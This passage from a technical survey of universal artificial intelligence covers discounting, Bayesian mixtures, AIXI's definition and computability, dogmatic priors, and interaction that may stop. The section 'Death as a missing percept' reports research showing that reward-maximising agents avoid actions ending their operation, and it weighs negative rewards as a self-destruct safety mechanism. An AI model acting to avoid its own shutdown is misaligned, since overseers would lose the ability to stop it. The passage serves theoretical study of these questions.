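Such an equilibrium always exists under the same conditions as an optimal policy, but there may be several with different values. For the two-step agent at the button, there are exactly two. In one, the agent presses at the first odd step, and in the other at the first even step. Each player presses exactly when it expects the next one to wait. The first equilibrium earns 1/2 and the second earns 2/3. The first player can select the better one by waiting, but Lattimore and Hutter have no general rule for choosing between equilibria, and they regard this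 as another reason to use consistent weights from the start. They also show that some equilibrium policies are not optimal for any single list of weights.

Later work has applied both parts of this theory. *Generalised Discount Functions* (2017) added arbitrary discounts to the AIXIjs demonstrations. It tested geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting on an agent that already knew a simple MDP, and the agent behaved as the theory predicts. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* applies the game between selves to MDPs whose discount factor varies with time.

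### When discounted and average reward agree

One way to avoid choosing a discount is to use the long-run average reward, the limit of $(r_1 + \dots + r_m)/m$ as $m$ grows. Hutter compares it with the limit of the discounted value $V_k$ as the agent's age $k$ grows, where $V_k$ is the weighted average of the rewards from step $k$ onward. He keeps the discount fixed. The more common comparison lets the discount factor approach 1, and researchers usually restrict it to MDPs where every state remains reachable.

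His main result is that if the weights never increase and both limits exist, the limits are equal. This holds for every bounded sequence of rewards, so the environment needn't be Markov or free of traps. But either limit may fail to exist, depending on how fast the horizon grows compared with the agent's age. Hutter measures this growth with the ratio $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$, which is constant for geometric discounting and proportional to $k$ for power discounting. If the ratio grows at least in proportion to $k$, the discounted limit exists whenever the average limit does. If it grows at most in proportion to $k$, the average limit exists whenever the discounted limit does. Under power discounting, therefore, either both limits exist or neither does.

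Three sequences of zeros and ones illustrate the possibilities. The last column uses a discount whose horizon grows faster than the agent's age:

| Rewards | Average | Geometric, 0.9 | Power, $1/(k(k+1))$ | $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | Alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | Swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
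| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the runs eventually become much longer than the geometric horizon, so an agent at the start of a run gives almost no weight to anything after the run ends. The power horizon grows fast enough to always cover many runs. In the third row, the runs grow in proportion to the agent's age, and only the last discount has a horizon long enough to average over more and more of them.

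Average and discounted reward can rank policies differently even when their limits are equal. In the button example, every policy has an average reward of 0, because a single reward is averaged over infinitely many steps. The discounted value late in the agent's life is also 0, as the theorem requires. But at step 1, with a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted reward is 0.547 for first pressing the button at step 3 and 0 for never pressing it.

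## Setting a prior over unknown environments and testing for Pareto optimality

An agent that doesn't know its environment must decide which environments to consider and how seriously to take each one. In this theory, the agent has a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments and gives each member $\nu$ a prior weight $w(\nu) > 0$. The weights sum to at most 1. The weighted average of the members is the Bayes mixture:

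$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$$

Suppose a player faces either the original two-lever machine, where L pays with probability 0.7 and R with probability 0.4, or its mirror image, where the probabilities are swapped. The player gives each machine a weight of 0.5. Under the mixture, each lever has a 0.55 probability of paying on the first press.

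### Why the agent's own actions are not evidence

After a history, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability of that history and rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability of the history includes the policy's factors:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\big[\prod_k \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\big]\,\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})}{\sum_{\rho} w(\rho)\,\big[\prod_k \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\big]\,\rho(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})} = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})}$$

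The bracketed product is the same in every term, so it cancels. Pressing L leaves the weight of the original machine at 0.5. If L then pays, the weight rises to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.20), or about 0.64, whether the player had a 90% or a 10% chance of pressing L.

The cancellation requires $\pi$ to be the same under every hypothesis. If we watch a stranger who knows which machine it is, the stranger's choice of lever is evidence because its probability differs between the two hypotheses. Agents that use a joint model of actions and percepts can similarly treat their own actions as evidence.

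The weights change the predictions as follows:

| History so far | Weight of the original machine | Chance that L pays next | Chance that R pays next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| L paid | 0.636 | 0.591 | 0.509 |
| L did not pay | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| L paid twice | 0.754 | 0.626 | 0.474 |

The payout chances in the mixture depend on the history, although those in each machine don't. The mixture is therefore an environment in the general sense but not a bandit, and we can plan in it with the Bellman equation. With two presses, an optimal policy is to press either lever first, then repeat it if it paid out and switch if it didn't. This earns 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.591 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 1.145 on average, compared with 1.1 if we ignore the payouts and 1.4 if we know the machine.

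For any fixed policy, the value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the members:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

Leike derives this property, the linearity of value in the environment, from the linearity of expectations. For optimal values, he proves only that the left-hand side is at most the right-hand side. In the example, 1.145 is less than 1.4 because the player must use a single policy for both machines, while the average of the optimal values uses a different policy for each.

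### The definition of AIXI

AIXI is an optimal policy for the Bayes mixture over all lower semicomputable chronological environments. "Chronological" means that percepts don't depend on later actions. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can approximate each probability from below with increasing accuracy, even if nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. Every computable environment has this property. The class also includes semimeasures, which may leave some probability unassigned.

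A program can list all the lower semicomputable environments, but no program can list exactly the computable ones. With a suitable prior, the mixture over the larger class is therefore also lower semicomputable and belongs to that class.

AIXI's prior favors simple environments. It gives each environment $\nu$ a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. An environment that needs 10 more bits than another has 1/1,024 of its weight. The lengths depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, a machine that can run the programs of any other Turing machine.

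A policy is optimal here if it attains the highest value in the mixture after every history. The existence theorem for summable discounts also applies to the mixture, so at least one such policy exists. The agent can replan at every step with its updated weights without abandoning its earlier plan, but Leike notes that this relies on time-consistent discounting.

The mixture is in the class, but AIXI is incomputable and therefore outside it. Ng and colleagues point out that when several AIXI agents share an environment, their hypotheses don't include the true environment.

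### Learning the value of one's own policy

A Bayesian agent does learn what its own behavior will earn. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\pi$ be the policy that the agent actually follows. If $\mu$ is in the class, then with probability 1,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty$$

This is on-policy value convergence. Hutter proved a weaker version, convergence in mean, in his 2005 book, and Leike proved convergence with probability 1. The policy must be fixed in advance as a rule for all histories, and the agent must follow the policy whose value it estimates. The rule can be a learning algorithm, so AIXI qualifies.

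The proof relies on the mixture giving every history at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability. If the mixture kept making large errors, its probability for the history would fall below that minimum. Ng and colleagues show that, for any fixed sequence of actions, the expected squared prediction errors, summed over all steps, are at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. This bound is 0.69 for a prior weight of 1/2, and only 69.3 for a prior weight of $2^{-100}$.

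This argument requires the problem to be realizable. Suppose L actually pays with probability 0.6, which matches neither the original machine nor its mirror image. A player who keeps pressing L will eventually put almost all the weight on the original machine, because 0.7 is the better fit, and will keep overestimating the payout rate by 0.1. Ng and colleagues' bound allows for this with an extra term, which here grows by about 0.023 with every press.

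Policy-independence matters less, because the theorem concerns only one policy. Even if percepts depend on that policy, some ordinary environment produces the same history distribution, and the agent's estimate converges as long as that environment is in the agent's class.

### Why nothing follows for actions never tried

Suppose L pays with probability 0.7 on every machine. R pays with probability 0.4 on ordinary machines and 0.9 on generous ones. The player gives a weight of 0.1 to the machine being generous, and it is generous.

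The first press of R has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a weight of 1 on the current step, always pressing L is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Even if a single press of R revealed which machine it was, starting with R would be worth only 0.45 + 9 × (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 6.93. The Bayes-optimal player therefore presses L.

L has the same payout probabilities on both machines, so the weight of the generous machine stays at 0.1 and the player keeps choosing L forever. The player correctly predicts an average of 0.7, as the convergence theorem guarantees, but R would earn 0.9.

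A more patient player, with a discount factor of 0.99, explores. Always pressing L is worth 70. The player can get about 70.5 by pressing R up to five times, returning to L for good at the first failure, and staying with R if all five presses succeed. The Bayes-optimal player must therefore try R at some point, but this particular plan abandons R on 41% of generous machines. Leike stresses that Bayes-optimal agents explore when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss, but they don't explore general classes of environments completely.

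### Pareto optimality and its proof

If an agent need not learn to act optimally, we can ask for something weaker. A policy $\pi$ is Pareto optimal in a class if no other policy has at least the same starting value in every environment and a higher starting value in one. Every policy that is optimal for a Bayes mixture passes this test:

1. Let $\pi^*$ be optimal for the mixture, and suppose that another policy $\pi'$ does at least as well in every environment and better in an environment $\rho$.
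2. Multiply each environment's starting values by its prior weight and add them up. Since $w(\rho) > 0$, the sum for $\pi'$ is strictly larger.
3. By linearity, these sums are the values of the two policies in the mixture. So $\pi'$ has a higher value there than $\pi^*$, which contradicts the optimality of $\pi^*$.

In a small class, the test can rule out bad policies. The values for two presses on the original machine and its mirror image are:

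| Policy | Original machine | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Always L | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Toss a coin before each press | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| First lever at random, then repeat after a payout and switch after none | 1.145 | 1.145 |

The coin-tossing policy is not Pareto optimal because the switching policy beats it on both machines. No policy can beat "Always L" on the original machine, so "Always L" is Pareto optimal.

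### Pareto optimality when the environment depends on the policy

The proof adds up starting values and never uses the product formula, so it also works for policy-dependent environments if we evaluate each policy in the environment it produces and choose the one with the highest weighted sum. The only additional condition is that a best policy exists, which policy-dependence can prevent.

Step-by-step planning can lose the property. Suppose Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't know how well the driver reads faces. As before, the rescue is worth 10,000 and the payment costs 100:

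| Policy | Driver who is always right | Driver who is right 90% of the time | Driver who takes everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in town | 9,900 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Refuse in town | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If the class contains only the two drivers who read faces, backward induction leads to refusing, because it starts in town, where refusing saves 100 whoever the driver was. But the best whole policy is to pay, which does better with both drivers. Refusing is therefore not Pareto optimal, whatever the prior weights are.

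If we add the driver who takes everyone, refusing becomes Pareto optimal again, because it earns 100 more with that driver. This is true even if the driver's weight is one in a billion, because Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the size of the weights. Adding even a very improbable environment can therefore make a policy Pareto optimal when it otherwise wouldn't be.

### In a large enough class, every policy passes

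Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, take this to its limit. They prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all lower semicomputable chronological environments. For any policy $\pi$ and any rival, the class contains what they call a "buddy environment", in which $\pi$ does better:

1. If the rival does better than $\pi$ somewhere, the two must act differently after some history that both can reach. Take the shortest such history, $h'$.
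2. Let the buddy environment reproduce the percepts of $h'$ regardless of the agent's actions.
3. If the next action is the one that $\pi$ takes, give a reward of 1 at every later step. Otherwise give 0 at every later step.

In the buddy environment, both policies earn the same rewards during $h'$, after which $\pi$ earns all the remaining reward and the rival earns none. The rival therefore does worse in this environment, so it doesn't Pareto dominate $\pi$. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because a program for it needs to store only one finite history and one action.

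Leike and Hutter consider deterministic policies, but the idea also works for random ones. One example is a machine that gives a reward of 1 on the first press, whichever lever it is, and on the second press gives a reward of 1 only for the other lever. The coin-tossing policy gets an average total reward of 1.5. The switching policy gets 1 because it repeats its lever after a reward, so it does not Pareto dominate the coin-tossing policy.

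The proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal is still correct, but a policy that always takes the same action is Pareto optimal too. Leike and Hutter add that each buddy environment is a POMDP with finitely many states, so the test is also useless for much smaller classes of environments. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) also lists Pareto optimality among the criteria too weak to be useful.

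### A prior that holds AIXI to any policy

Leike and Hutter's other main result concerns the prior. The theory allows many choices of prior, because any universal mixture remains universal if we add weight to one environment in the class.

Their "dogmatic prior" uses this freedom. Choose a computable policy $\pi$, a universal mixture $\xi$ and a small number $\varepsilon > 0$. Let the environment $\nu$ behave exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would. After any other action, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The new mixture is

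$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to its percepts, so their normalized weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, respectively. A different action has value 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value under the mixture is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. As long as the value of continuing with $\pi$ under $\xi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the action that $\pi$ takes is the only optimal one.

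For example, let $\pi$ be "always press R" on the original two-lever machine, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The agent gives hell a weight of about 0.91, so it values pressing L at no more than 0.09. R yields 0.4 on average, and the agent's estimate of its value converges to 0.4. Unless this estimate falls to 0.1 or below, the agent never tries L or learns that L yields 0.7.

A dogmatic prior differs from high confidence in the wrong machine, which experience can correct. Suppose a player gives the original machine a weight of 0.999, but the actual machine is its mirror image. The player presses L, and its payout rate of 0.4 is evidence against the original machine. On average, about 36 presses make the two weights equal. An agent with the dogmatic prior never gets evidence against hell, because it avoids the only action that could provide it.

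*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that AIXI can get stuck on any bandit arm, or in any MDP loop, that has a positive expected reward. If AIXI's task is to predict bits, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. Any Bayesian agent can fail in these ways if its class contains the right environments and the prior can be chosen freely.

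One exception is an agent that maximizes only the next reward. It succeeds at predicting bits because possible later punishments don't affect its choices. In MDPs where every policy eventually reaches every state, a Bayes-optimal agent whose effective horizon grows without limit also learns to act optimally.

For agents with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior". When there are two possible actions, their modified universal machine reads $m$ extra random bits from the start of each program and uses them to choose which of the agent's actions to flip. Percepts then have the same probabilities whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

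### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. With discounting, the score of a policy is its starting value in a universal mixture:

$$\Upsilon_{\xi}(\pi) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu} = V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

AIXI has the highest score by definition if the measure uses the same mixture as AIXI. With a different mixture, the ranking can reverse. Leike and Hutter define an environment where the first action of a given AIXI leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If a new mixture gives this environment a weight of 0.99 and the original mixture a weight of 0.01, the original AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

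We can also keep the measure fixed and change AIXI's prior. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a computable policy whose score is arbitrarily close to the minimum. For every computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is also a measure under which its score is arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is subjective. It can still be useful for comparing agents once everyone has agreed on a universal machine, but the comparison is only as informative as that choice, and the formula provides no basis for preferring one machine to another.

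### Can a better prior solve the problem?

Hutter presented AIXI in 2003 as a theory without parameters. The choice of universal machine seemed harmless because it matters little for prediction, where it changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. A predictor receives the next observation whatever it predicted, so evidence eventually corrects a bad prior. An agent's prior affects its actions and therefore which observations it receives, and Leike and Hutter show that no comparable guarantee can hold for AIXI.

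One response is that these priors are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they found no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller had earlier tried to define one using a stationary distribution over universal machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

Another idea is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard reference machine, and be simulated by it, with few extra bits. This limits the indifference prior, because its machine needs $m$ extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. But with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the machine for a dogmatic prior needs only about 7. The number of extra bits the reference machine needs to simulate the dogmatic prior's machine depends mainly on the complexity of $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, so it is small for a dogma as simple as "always press R". We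 would also still have to choose the reference machine.

In the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant accepts the result but blames the prior rather than AIXI's design. They argue that a universal prior isn't good enough for making decisions, and that we need to work out which prior is correct. A Bayesian can add that an agent that considers hell 91% likely is right to avoid it. This defends the agent's reasoning but doesn't help a designer who wants the agent to find the better lever.

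Others keep the prior and add exploration. Leike and Hutter say this can lessen the problem, but they warn that it can require actions the agent itself expects to lose a lot of reward. They leave open what a good criterion of optimality would be. Catt still describes AIXI as Bayes-optimal, but most of the thesis's work on optimality concerns agents that explore more.

The abstract of *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". The 2015 paper also accepted AIXI in this role, but only as a theory relative to the choice of universal machine. The book's abstract also describes AIXI as an agent that learns to act optimally in unknown environments. This claim is too strong without a restriction on the prior or the environments, because an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can press the worse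 lever forever.

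## Giving a value to interaction that may stop

AIXI's candidate environments are programs, and a program may never produce its next percept. Suppose a program prints a reward of 1, then searches for an odd perfect number (an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors), and prints another reward only if it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the program will ever print again. No algorithm can identify all the programs that fall silent, because that would solve the halting problem. AIXI's mixture therefore includes them as semimeasures. After a history and an action, the missing probability is

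$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

A mixture's missing probability is the average of its members' missing probabilities, weighted by their current weights. If the program above has a weight of 0.05 and never prints again, while every other hypothesis is certain to continue, the mixture leaves 0.05 unassigned at the second step. If a second percept arrives, the program's weight falls to zero.

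### How a reward shift changes the best action

The Bellman equation sums over percepts, so an outcome without a percept adds nothing to the sum. This implicitly gives stopping a value of 0.

In a constructed example, lever L pays 0.5, but the interaction stops with probability 0.1 before each payment. Lever R pays 0.3 and never stops the interaction. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a weight of 1 on the current step, always pressing R is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.0. The value $v$ of always pressing L satisfies

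$$v = 0.9\,(0.5 + 0.9v), \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{0.45}{0.19} \approx 2.37$$

R is the better lever. If we subtract 1 from every reward, L gives −0.5 and R gives −0.7. R is then worth −7 and L about −2.37, so L becomes the better lever. This is because stopping now prevents future losses instead of future gains.

Adding a constant $d$ to every reward changes a policy's value by $d$ times the expected discounted number of rewards it receives. This number is 10 for R and 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74, for L. If the interaction never stopped, it would be 10 for every policy, and the shift couldn't change their ranking. Here, subtracting more than 0.12 from every reward reverses the ranking. The rewards can still be positive when this happens, since subtracting 0.12 leaves rewards of 0.38 and 0.18.

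This is why Leike's rule for rescaling rewards requires probabilities that sum to one. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless even if the interaction may stop. *On the Computability of AIXI* allows replacing $r$ with $cr + d$ for any real $c$, but a negative $c$ would reverse the agent's preferences.

### Death as a missing percept

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. By their definition, an agent dies at step $t$ if the environment doesn't produce the percept $e_t$. A policy chooses actions only after histories that end in a percept, so the agent can't act again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies the same reading to policies. If a policy's action probabilities sum to less than one, the agent may fail to act, after which it no longer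 exists.

Death can also mean entering an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. Martin and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximizes value. They take an environment $\mu$ and build a second environment $\mu'$ as follows:

1. Add a new "death percept" with a reward of 0.
2. Give it the probability that is missing from $\mu$, and leave all other probabilities unchanged.
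3. Once it has occurred, repeat it forever.

The probabilities in $\mu'$ sum to one. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because the added histories give only zero reward from the death percept onward.

A modeler can also use this construction to fix the problem, because making the end explicit lets them choose its reward. In the lever example, subtracting 1 from the end's reward as well makes the end worth −10 from the moment the interaction stops. Always pressing L is then worth −1.45/0.19, or about −7.63, and R is still better at −7.

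Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent that knows its environment, assuming that some action has a nonzero value. If rewards are bounded and non-negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end the interaction immediately. If rewards are bounded and negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Death has the same value as receiving zero reward forever, which is the worst possible outcome ("hell") when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best possible outcome when they lie between −1 and 0.

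These results don't cover actions that only risk ending the interaction. If L gave a reward of 1 instead of 0.5, always pressing it would have a value of 4.74, and an agent with only positive rewards would accept the 10% risk at every press.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety mechanism, because an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would have a reason to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to self-destruct is a significant design problem.

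### What an agent learns by surviving

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate the risk, but it can never observe its own death. Suppose a player gives equal weight to two machines. On the risky one, L stops the interaction with probability 0.1 at each press, as before. On the safe one, it never does. Each time L pays, the odds of the risky machine are multiplied by 0.9:

| Payments received from L | Weight of the risky machine | Estimated chance that the next press stops the interaction |
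|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.026 |
| 44 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

On the risky machine, the true chance is always 0.1. The player initially values always pressing L at 0.5 × 2.37 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.68. This is more than the 3.0 from R, so the player chooses L. Each payment then makes L look better. A player who knew the machine was risky would press R.

Martin and colleagues prove the general version. Let $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ be the environment obtained from a risky $\mu$ by rescaling its percept probabilities to sum to one. If the agent's class of environments contains both, the weight of $\mu$ relative to $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ never rises on any history. They attribute this to an observation selection effect, since the agent sees only histories in which it has survived.

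The weights given by Bayes' rule are right on average across the surviving players, but they are misleading for a player whose machine is risky. If many players start, half on risky machines and half on safe ones, and all keep pressing L, about 26% of those still playing after ten presses will be on risky machines.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death on the actions it takes goes to zero with probability 1 in any computable environment, safe or risky. We learn little from this limit about a machine with a constant risk of death, because almost no run of it lasts forever. The result about relative weights is more informative, because it applies to every finite history.

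On-policy value convergence doesn't protect the player either. The player's estimate of L's value rises toward 5.0, while the true value on the risky machine remains 2.37. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what happens as the history grows without end, because an endless history of pressing L has probability zero on the risky machine.

AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence about whether jumping is fatal. It becomes confident that it will survive if it keeps acting as it does now, but not that every action is safe.

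### Normalizing the probabilities

One remedy is to divide the percept probabilities at each step by their sum:

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\sum_{e}\nu(e \mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

This is Solomonoff normalization, named after Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI extends. In the lever example, it turns L's 0.9 chance of giving a reward into certainty. L is then worth 5.0 and R 3.0, or −5 and −7 after subtracting 1 from every reward. The ranking no longer depends on the shift, but the agent ignores a real risk and chooses the wrong lever.

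Normalization makes more sense if a program that makes no prediction is treated as failing to predict rather than as predicting death. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, normalizing the mixture roughly means ignoring the programs that make no prediction at a given step and reweighting the others. The paper reports no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death, but it finds no canonical way to redistribute that probability.

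Normalization can also stop an agent that seeks information from choosing an uninformative action. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes an agent that seeks high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its percepts are. The agent considers two environments equally likely. Action α produces a percept with probability 0.1, and the percept reveals which environment the agent is in. Action β produces a percept with probability 0.5, but the percept is the same in both environments. Without normalization, α scores 0.432 and β scores 0.5, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing about its environment. With normalization, α scores 1 and β scores 0, so it chooses α.

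Leike and Hutter show that, for prediction without actions, the conditional probabilities of Solomonoff's universal prior are limit computable with or without normalization. This means a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to each probability, even if nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. They also consider removing every program that eventually stops producing output. On some universal machines, the resulting prior isn't limit computable.

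### Recursive and iterative values

Even without normalization, there are two ways to extend value to an infinite future. For a deterministic policy, the values at the start are

$$V = \frac{1}{\Gamma_1}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{1:k}}\gamma_k r_k\,\nu(e_{1:k} \parallel a_{1:k})$$

$$W = \frac{1}{\Gamma_1}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}\nu(e_{1:m} \parallel a_{1:m})\sum_{k=1}^{m}\gamma_k r_k$$

The recursive value $V$ satisfies the Bellman equation and weights each reward by the probability that the interaction lasts long enough to deliver it. The iterative value $W$ weights the same reward by the probability that the interaction reaches step $m$, and then lets $m$ grow. In the limit, only rewards from histories that never end count. (The letters follow the 2017 paper. *On the Computability of AIXI* uses them the other way around.)

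Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with two actions. One gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward $\varepsilon$, after which the environment continues forever with rewards of 0. The recursive value is higher for the first action, but the iterative value is higher for the second because it doesn't count the reward of 1. They conclude that only the recursive value correctly represents expected reward.

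In the lever example, always pressing L has an iterative value of 0, because the chance of surviving $m$ presses is $0.9^m$, which goes to 0 as $m$ grows. R has a value of 3.0, so it is better than L. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers R's value to −7 but leaves L's at 0, which makes L better. So the iterative value doesn't solve the problem of reward shifts either.

Hutter's 2005 book used the iterative value to define AIXI with an infinite horizon, so anyone quoting an older result should check which value it uses. The two values are equal if the environment never stops.

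### How far AIXI is from being computable

The choice of value function also affects whether a program can approximate AIXI. With non-negative rewards, looking further ahead can only increase the recursive sum, so a program can keep raising its lower bound. The iterative sum can fall when a later stop cancels rewards that the program already counted.

Leike and Hutter measure the difficulty with halting oracles, imaginary devices that decide whether a program halts. A level 1 oracle does this for ordinary programs, a level 2 oracle for programs that use a level 1 oracle, and so on. These levels are always sufficient:

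| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within a fixed ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Known environment that never stops | Level 1 | No oracle |
| AIXI with the recursive value | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| AIXI with the iterative value | Level 3 | Level 2 |

The first row assumes a computable discount. Level 1 is the same as limit computability, the most that an ordinary program can approach. Near-optimal AIXI is therefore limit computable with the recursive value, but for some universal machines it is not limit computable with the iterative value. *On the Computability of AIXI* shows that this difference disappears if the agent has a fixed, finite lifetime.

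Exactly optimal policies need a higher level because the agent must determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. An agent that accepts a small error doesn't have to determine this, and the error can shrink toward zero over time.

No version of AIXI is computable. The proof supposes that a program computes AIXI's policy and derives a contradiction:

1. Build an environment that runs this program. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions match the program's output, and a reward of 1 forever after the first mismatch.
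2. This environment is computable, so it has some prior weight $w > 0$. It predicts every percept with certainty, so its weight never falls below $w$ while AIXI follows the program.
3. By on-policy value convergence, AIXI's estimate of its own value goes to 0 and eventually drops below $w$.
4. A different action is worth at least $w$, because it would earn the maximum reward in this environment. AIXI must therefore deviate from the program that supposedly computes its policy.

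The environment satisfies policy-independence, because it contains a fixed program and responds only to the agent's actions.

### Missing probability as ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proposes a different interpretation, in which missing probability means that the agent doesn't know what comes next. A semimeasure then represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, each of which assigns the missing probability to continuations of the history in a different way. The agent evaluates a policy with the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative total reward $f$ is

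$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\,db$$

Here $\nu(f \ge b)$ is the probability guaranteed by the semimeasure that the total is at least $b$. Suppose a single press of L can only give a reward of 0.3 or 0.5. A reward of at least 0.3 is certain, and a reward above 0.3 has a guaranteed probability of 0.9. The integral is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.48. This equals 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3, the expected reward if the missing probability goes to the worst possible percept.

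In general, the Choquet integral is the lowest expectation in the set, so maximizing it is a worst-case rule, as in the Nirvana trick. The paper proves that the Choquet integral equals the recursive value if rewards are non-negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever.

For the lever example, the result depends on which rewards count as possible:

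| Possible rewards before the shift | L | R | L after subtracting 1 | R after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.3 and 0.5 | 2.37 | 3.00 | −7.63 | −7.00 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 3.95 | 3.00 | −6.05 | −7.00 |

Subtracting 1 no longer changes which lever is better, because the worst reward shifts too. But the choice now depends on whether the modeler lists 0 as a possible reward, even though neither lever gives a reward of 0.

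The same thing happens in the paper's "perilous" environment. One action safely gives a reward of 1, while the other has an even chance of giving 2 or stopping the interaction with no reward. The discount weights halve at every step. Always taking the safe action has a value of 1, and always taking the risky one has a recursive value of 2/3. Since 0 isn't a possible reward, the worst continuation after a stop is a reward of 1 forever, and the Choquet integral for the risky policy is 4/3.

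The Choquet integral also has a computational advantage. For continuous, non-negative utilities that a program can approximate from below, the optimal value at the start can also be approximated from below. If missing probability is interpreted as death, this approximation is generally impossible with negative rewards. The paper notes that this advantage doesn't directly improve the existing result for near-optimal AIXI, which needs only limit computability. It also says that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggests that a philosophically justified normalization might be a better answer.

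## Placing the objective in a reward signal, in histories or in models of the world

So far, the agent's objective has arrived as a number in each percept. A designer can instead write a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. The function can score the history so far, an entire infinite history, or the state of the world behind the percepts. In each case, the value of a policy at the start is an expectation:

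| What carries the objective | Value of the policy $\pi$ | Sufficient condition for an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the percept | $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[\sum_k \gamma_k r_k\big]$ | Bounded rewards, summable discount |
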